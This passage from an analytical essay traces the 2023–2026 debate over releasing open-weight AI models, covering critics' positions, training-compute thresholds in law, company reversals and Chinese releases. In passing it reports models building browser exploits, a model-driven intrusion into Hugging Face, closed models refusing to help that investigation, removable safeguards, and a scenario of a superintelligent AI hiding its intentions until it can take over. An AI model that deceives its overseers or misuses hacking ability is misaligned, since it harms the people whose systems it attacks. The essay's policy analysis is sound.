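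| Firefox exploits, September and October | GLM-5.3 built them in Epoch AI's experiment | Certain, but only in an experiment |
| October vulnerabilities | Researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws | Suspected; the number of flaws does not reveal which tools found them |
| Binance theft, October | The exchange paused withdrawals | Speculative |

Dream's finding in the Taiwanese case does not establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, although they may have. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

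Investigators are also more likely to trace an attack to a closed model than to an open one. OpenAI could identify the models that entered Hugging Face because they were its own. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, and a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Nobody has such records for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people run themselves. An investigator may recover the attacker's software or some notes, but will often see only the damage. Public reports would probably show only a small part of any attacks that used open models, so a short list of attributed attacks is weak evidence that the true number is low.

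## Who moved toward capability thresholds, and why

By the summer of 2026, the best-known critics of open weights were asking for tests before a release, and hardly anyone was asking developers to stop releasing weights altogether. Statements with known dates from the same people and companies cast doubt on the idea that the critics had once opposed all releases and settled for thresholds when the disasters they predicted failed to arrive.

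What people said about particular models is a poor guide to whether they changed their minds, so we have to compare their rules for which models to withhold. A critic who has always wanted to withhold only models that can build working exploits would have accepted Llama 2 in 2023 and opposed GLM-5.3 in 2026, because the models improved.

### The demand to stop all releases

The position closest to never releasing weights came from activists who scheduled a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office for September 29, 2023. They demanded that the company stop releasing weights publicly and called such releases "irreversible proliferation", according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The organizer, Holly Elmore, singled out Meta because, unlike other top laboratories, it planned to keep releasing weights.

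The invitation, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, set no level of ability below which a release would be acceptable. It argued that Meta's models are unsafe because anyone can remove their safety measures. Since this is true of open-weight chatbots in general, the argument, taken literally, rules out all of them until somebody invents safeguards that can't be removed. But the invitation also asked for "responsible release" and warned about the more advanced models Meta would release next, so some protesters may have objected only to those.

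Other people who worried about AI objected to the wording. In the comments on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, one person wrote that current models were nowhere near dangerous enough to justify the wording, and expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm. This commenter advised the organizers to criticize Meta's policy for what future models might do, so that proposals to prevent a real catastrophe in five or ten years would not follow a history of false alarms. Someone replied that the public would not notice such a fine distinction, but also wanted a conditional rule, under which frontier models would have to meet a long list of safety criteria before deployment, as nuclear power plants do.

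### Critics who began with conditions

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues took a conditional position that same month in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the Centre for the Governance of AI paper whose biology citations 1a3orn followed. They argued that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models likely to arrive soon might outweigh the benefits. They said developers should not release those models openly, at least at first, and should look for other ways to share them.

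Three years later Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, said the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) summarizes the interview. Her emphasis was different, but the 2023 paper had already listed decentralized control as a benefit of openness. Her later remark doesn't indicate that she would now release a model she would have withheld before.

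Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has had to defend his consistency more publicly. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, he objected to where open-source models were heading. He said their scaling was going down "a very dangerous path" because a developer loses all control over a model after an uncontrolled release, according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. He also supported tests that would stop dangerous models before deployment, which he called "prior restraint", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. He expected the tests to miss something at least once, so he wanted a way to recall models too. Nobody can recall open weights, so an open release could never fully meet that condition.

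In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that the tests should show whether open models add risk.

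Amodei's positions in 2023 and 2026 are close, since he wanted tests before release in both years. By 2026 his tone toward open models was friendlier and he no longer listed recall among his demands, although he still noted that developers cannot withdraw open weights. He also wrote that he had held his positions for many years and had set them out that January in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay discusses misuse, but *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that the essay never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words, so it is not evidence that he held a consistent view about them.

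His denial is accurate about a ban on all open-weight models, but he did not say what should happen to a model that fails the test. If its developer may not release it, the rule bans some open-weight models, and the passing score determines how many. Two months later, Anthropic's own researchers concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. A test that reflected their judgment would presumably have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, which was then the most capable open model at hacking.

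A common test would also be harder for open developers to pass, since they cannot make up for a worrying result with filters and account bans. That may be fair, because the risks differ, but it means that testing "open and closed alike" would not give both the same chance of passing. Amodei did mention research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer.

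The other two witnesses in 2023 had also proposed conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wanted the government to define which future releases needed careful evaluation first, and to keep updating the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that open-source developers might have to accept liability for releasing something "ripe for misuse".

### Alexander's change of mind

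Scott Alexander moved further than any of them. In 2015 he thought AI designs should probably be no more open than nuclear weapons if a hard takeoff was a serious possibility. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he described himself as neutral about open weights. He explained that he and other early critics of OpenAI had not known how much computing power AI would need, and had imagined that a leaked algorithm would let anyone match a frontier laboratory. In his view, people who download today's models can use them but cannot improve on them, though that overstates the limit. Fine-tuning can improve a model at a particular task, but few people could build the next frontier model from a download.

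The rest of his case is political. He thinks voters and governments resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact to the first small one. He therefore argues that safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning, above all a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. He expects misuse of open models to give warning. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, or a clumsy terrorist would use a model and kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban open weights without help from safety advocates.

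Alexander acknowledged the strongest objection, that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it between the time AI makes it twice as effective and the time AI makes it a thousand times as effective. The 36 biological attacks in 50 years that Mouton and colleagues cited come to 0.72 a year. If attacks happen independently at that rate, the chance of a year without one is

e^(−0.72) ≈ 0.49.

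If AI took only a year to go from the first level to the second, a small warning attack would come first only about half the time. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would improve the odds of a warning, and thinks hacking would alarm governments anyway. But a ban after the first attack would stop only later releases. The model used in the attack would remain in circulation, so Alexander's plan to wait works best if that model is much less dangerous than the ones the ban would prevent.

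### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have generally had to base their limits on the size of a model's training run, because they had no agreed measure of dangerous ability.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
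| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties fall on large companies | Developers publish a safety framework, including their own thresholds | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the European Commission can add others | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
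| US framework for frontier models | Hacking ability on a classified test | Early government access, if the developer agrees | Voluntary; announced in June 2026 |

Open-weight developers worried about SB 1047 because it covered altered versions of their models as well as the originals. Before releasing weights, they would have had to consider what other people could do with them. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which fits Amodei's position before and since. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous.

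GLM-5.3 later gave that objection some support. A regulator who looked only at a model's original training run would have missed the hacking ability that Z.ai added by training GLM-5.2 further. Counting the additional training would help, but the same amount of computing also produces more capable models each year as methods improve.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. For models that do, open and closed developers have the same basic duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code that explains how to meet those duties recognizes that open developers can't easily monitor misuse, so it asks them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

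The American framework comes closest to a real capability threshold. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announced a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and identifying "covered frontier models". The framework at first exempted open-weight models, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told industry executives on August 4 that they were considering including them. By mid-August, the White House planned to include open models once they could hack as well as Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, which cited WIRED. This threshold is specific, but cooperation is voluntary for developers who reach it.

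*Beyond the Binary* proposes stricter release conditions for more capable models. In a shorter version published in Transformer, its authors suggest that only verified users might get the weights of some future models, and only for approved purposes. Newsroom America reports that many experts prefer a staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up.

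Meta tried to restrict LLaMA's weights to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights leaked. If 1,000 people hold a model's weights and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A staged release avoids this problem if early users access the model through the developer's service, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

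### Developers change course

Meta made the most ambitious case for openness in July 2024, in Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that wide access would let large, responsible institutions check the power of smaller bad actors. Altman had made a similar argument in 2015. But Zuckerberg, the leading defender of openness, had told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. He did not specify which ability would rule out a release.

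In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Brooks noted that August, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), that Meta had also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model. Safety may not have been the reason. The Llama 4 models had disappointed people, and a company spending heavily to catch up has commercial reasons to keep its best work to itself.

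By August 2026 Meta was releasing weights again, starting with a fairly small model called Muse Glimmer, and had promised to release those of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg called for "delivering superintelligence to everyone" in a 6,500-word manifesto. Transformer quotes him as complaining that it seems "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. Meta had become more cautious and then less so within about a year. Bostrom warned in 2016 that a promise of openness is worth little if the laboratory can withdraw it, and his warning applies to Meta as well as it did to OpenAI.

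OpenAI changed its position on openness more than once. In October 2022 Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money (email reproduced in Willison, 2026). By 2023 OpenAI had rejected its old openness as "just not wise" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). Two years later it released gpt-oss, partly to stop being on the "wrong side of history", according to Goldman (2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

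In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman explained that OpenAI had released its own models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers, but that open-weight models were now only a few months behind.

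Brockman urged organizations to use the remaining weeks to find and repair their flaws, but he neither asked anyone to stop the release nor proposed a threshold. He was hopeful about the longer term because AI could write more secure code and prove mathematically that some software is safe, which might permanently favor defenders. As a small demonstration, he had ChatGPT check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. The site was simple and he owned it outright, so the test is weak evidence about old software in a hospital that cannot interrupt its work.

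Greg Brockman admitted that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown that OpenAI underestimated its models' hacking ability. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments and divided its work among other teams. A capability threshold depends on accurate measurement, and a developer that underestimated an open-weight model could not correct the mistake after releasing it.

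Z.ai took another step toward caution with a staged release of GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reported that a researcher at Concordia AI saw the delay as a sign that Chinese management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and did not publish a threshold of hacking ability at which it would keep the weights closed.

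### The industry letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026, repeated the arguments of 2015 and urged US policymakers not to prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face; Willison counted 235 companies in all. Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out. The letter came after Kimi K3 appeared and approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

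In 2015 Altman feared a single AI so powerful that nothing could counteract it. The letter addresses a more ordinary kind of concentration, arguing that if everybody relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, competition weakens, and a few providers control a critical technology. Customers with open weights can keep their own data and change suppliers. These benefits are easier to observe than protection from a future superintelligence, but they justify less risk. Preventing a permanent dictatorship might outweigh a pandemic in a way that convenience for customers would not.

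The letter's claim about defenders also differs from Altman's. He had expected the well-meaning majority to restrain a few bad actors. The companies argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and respond to attacks. But this does not mean everyone must be able to download those models, since Anthropic and OpenAI supply vetted defenders through closed services. The argument holds only if closed access fails too many defenders, and the letter offers no evidence that it does. It could have cited Hugging Face's account of how closed models refused to help with its investigation.

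Unlike OpenAI's founders in 2015, the signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and nobody can easily trace altered versions. They asked for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". This is compatible with a capability threshold if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, but if a demonstration requires victims, the protections would come too late for a pathogen.

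Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and help competition in at least some uses. He rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defense would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development.

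He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but it could settle only some of them. A test can measure how much a model helps somebody make a virus, but not how quickly a country would produce and distribute a vaccine. To decide whether biology favors attackers, a government also needs to know the state of its own defenses, and it could change the answer by improving them.

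### Who gains from each position

Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his goal. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had a financial interest in customers continuing to pay for closed models. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, but less than it would burden a rival that gives its weights away.

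The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia makes chips used to run open models, and Transformer reported that Nvidia executives expected the company's next open model to increase demand for those chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power whichever model a customer chooses. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Start-ups that build products on free weights would have to pay for models if those weights were no longer available.

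Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain, because both companies mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Google and OpenAI may sincerely support openness. But the letter did not oblige anybody to release anything, and Altman's 2022 email shows that OpenAI had considered how a free model might hurt its competitors. A company's signature also did not represent the views of all its staff. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, joined Amodei and more than a thousand employees of AI companies in signing a petition that asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

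These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not make those claims false. The argument that vaccines take years to make is the same when it comes from a biologist with no shares in Anthropic.

### What explains the shift

Measured results cannot explain why critics first adopted conditions, because Seger and Amodei stated theirs in 2023, before RAND or OpenAI had published a controlled study of biological uplift. Later studies affected where people thought the line should be and how urgently it was needed. The small gains found in 2024 made it hard to argue for restricting the models of that time. After the hacking results of 2026, the US government could use a specific model, Claude Mythos, to define a capability level.

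The low harm from early models probably influenced undecided people more than those with fixed positions. It made demands to withhold weaker models look excessive, as the commenter on the Meta protest had feared. Lambert used the same kind of evidence about GLM-5.3 but became less comfortable with it after October's security disclosures. A record of little harm is poor evidence about later models, so it favors a capability threshold over either extreme.

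Safety research gives some people who worry about AI risk a reason to want open weights. Researchers outside the large companies need the weights to study how a model works internally and to change it freely. Someone who fears an AI takeover above all could therefore accept a release that he expects to cause deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release adds a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If a takeover would kill four billion people, and research on the weights lowers its probability by one in 10,000, that research saves 400,000 expected lives.

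The comparison depends almost entirely on the second probability, which nobody knows how to measure. If the research lowered the chance of a takeover by only one in a million, the release would save 4,000 expected lives but cause more expected deaths than that in its first year. Companies could also remove much of the release's advantage by giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models. The people who might die in the pandemic have not agreed to the exchange, and better estimates would not answer that moral objection.

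Chinese releases best explain why proposals for a ban lost their appeal in the United States. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not affect criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, added that if American developers left the field, people in other countries would use Chinese models. He wanted the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met performance and safety standards. This reasoning applies less well to a model that only an American company can build. If no foreign rival will match it for six months, an American rule can delay its spread by about that long.

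Alexander was unusual in openly giving a political reason. He thought that fighting the coalition for open weights would use up all the influence of people concerned about superintelligence, and still fail. He also wrote that most AI safety organizations had stayed quietly neutral. Their silence is hard to interpret. An organization may say nothing because it has changed its mind, was never opposed, or is saving its influence for other issues, and only the first would be a real shift.

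### People who did not move

Ben Brooks argued in August 2025 that speculative risks should not keep the most capable models behind paywalls, because doing so could lead to "digital feudalism". He objected to open models staying behind the frontier at all because, in his view, even a threshold that rises with the best closed model leaves the public permanently dependent on a few companies. Alexander predicts that open weights will not last, but he shares the concern. He wrote that owning one's AI could be the difference between living as a free farmer and living as a serf.

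The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* expresses great alarm about open models but opposes regulating them now. It argues that nearly all the defenses Amodei had proposed fail once anyone can download the weights. The only substitute it identifies is worldwide surveillance of people who run AI, which it describes as dangerous in itself and impossible to arrange in time. It therefore calls for people to look for alternatives before the risks become extreme.

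Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had given the essay's writer a more relaxed answer. He expected that by the time open models became dangerous, closed models would be so far ahead that governments could use them to find terrorists and limit the damage. In 2026 closed models led by several months. That lead would be far too small unless progress became so fast that a few months made an enormous difference, as Kokotajlo expected.

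### A threshold that binds only the cautious

*Beyond the Binary* raises the most practical objection to voluntary thresholds, which is that even if one company judges a model too dangerous to release, another can release a similar one with hardly any evaluation. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Meta had released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

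Something similar may already have happened in biology. SecureBio estimated that Kimi K3's biological abilities were about 8.1 months behind the closed frontier, according to Transformer. K3 would then match the best closed models of around November 2025, half a year after Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. K3 refused 26.9 percent of hazardous biology requests, compared with over 90 percent for the top closed models. If the estimate is right, Moonshot openly released a model that Anthropic's rules would probably have kept closed, and Anthropic's restraint delayed the spread of that ability by months.

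Such a delay still has some value, and it lasts until another developer releases the same ability. If a cautious developer could release a dangerous ability in March but holds back, and the next developer willing to release it reaches it in November, the delay is eight months. If three other developers are due to reach it in April, the delay is one month. A threshold that covers all but one developer therefore adds little delay beyond a threshold that covers only the leader, if the holdout is close behind. Competition can also lead cautious developers to relax their limits. Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in 2026, and Transformer reports that it cited the pressure to keep up.

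Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Hedlin argued that the United States would be more credible in such talks if it had its own frontier open models, since otherwise China could see a proposed limit as an attempt to cripple its industry.

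Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and it gained prestige and foreign users from them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on China's own interests might lead the government to restrict releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely.

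The American government has less direct influence over those releases. Its framework for testing frontier models is separate from any restriction on Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials had earlier considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Such a rule would affect hospitals and banks that rent hosted models, but not a criminal who already has the weights on his own machine.
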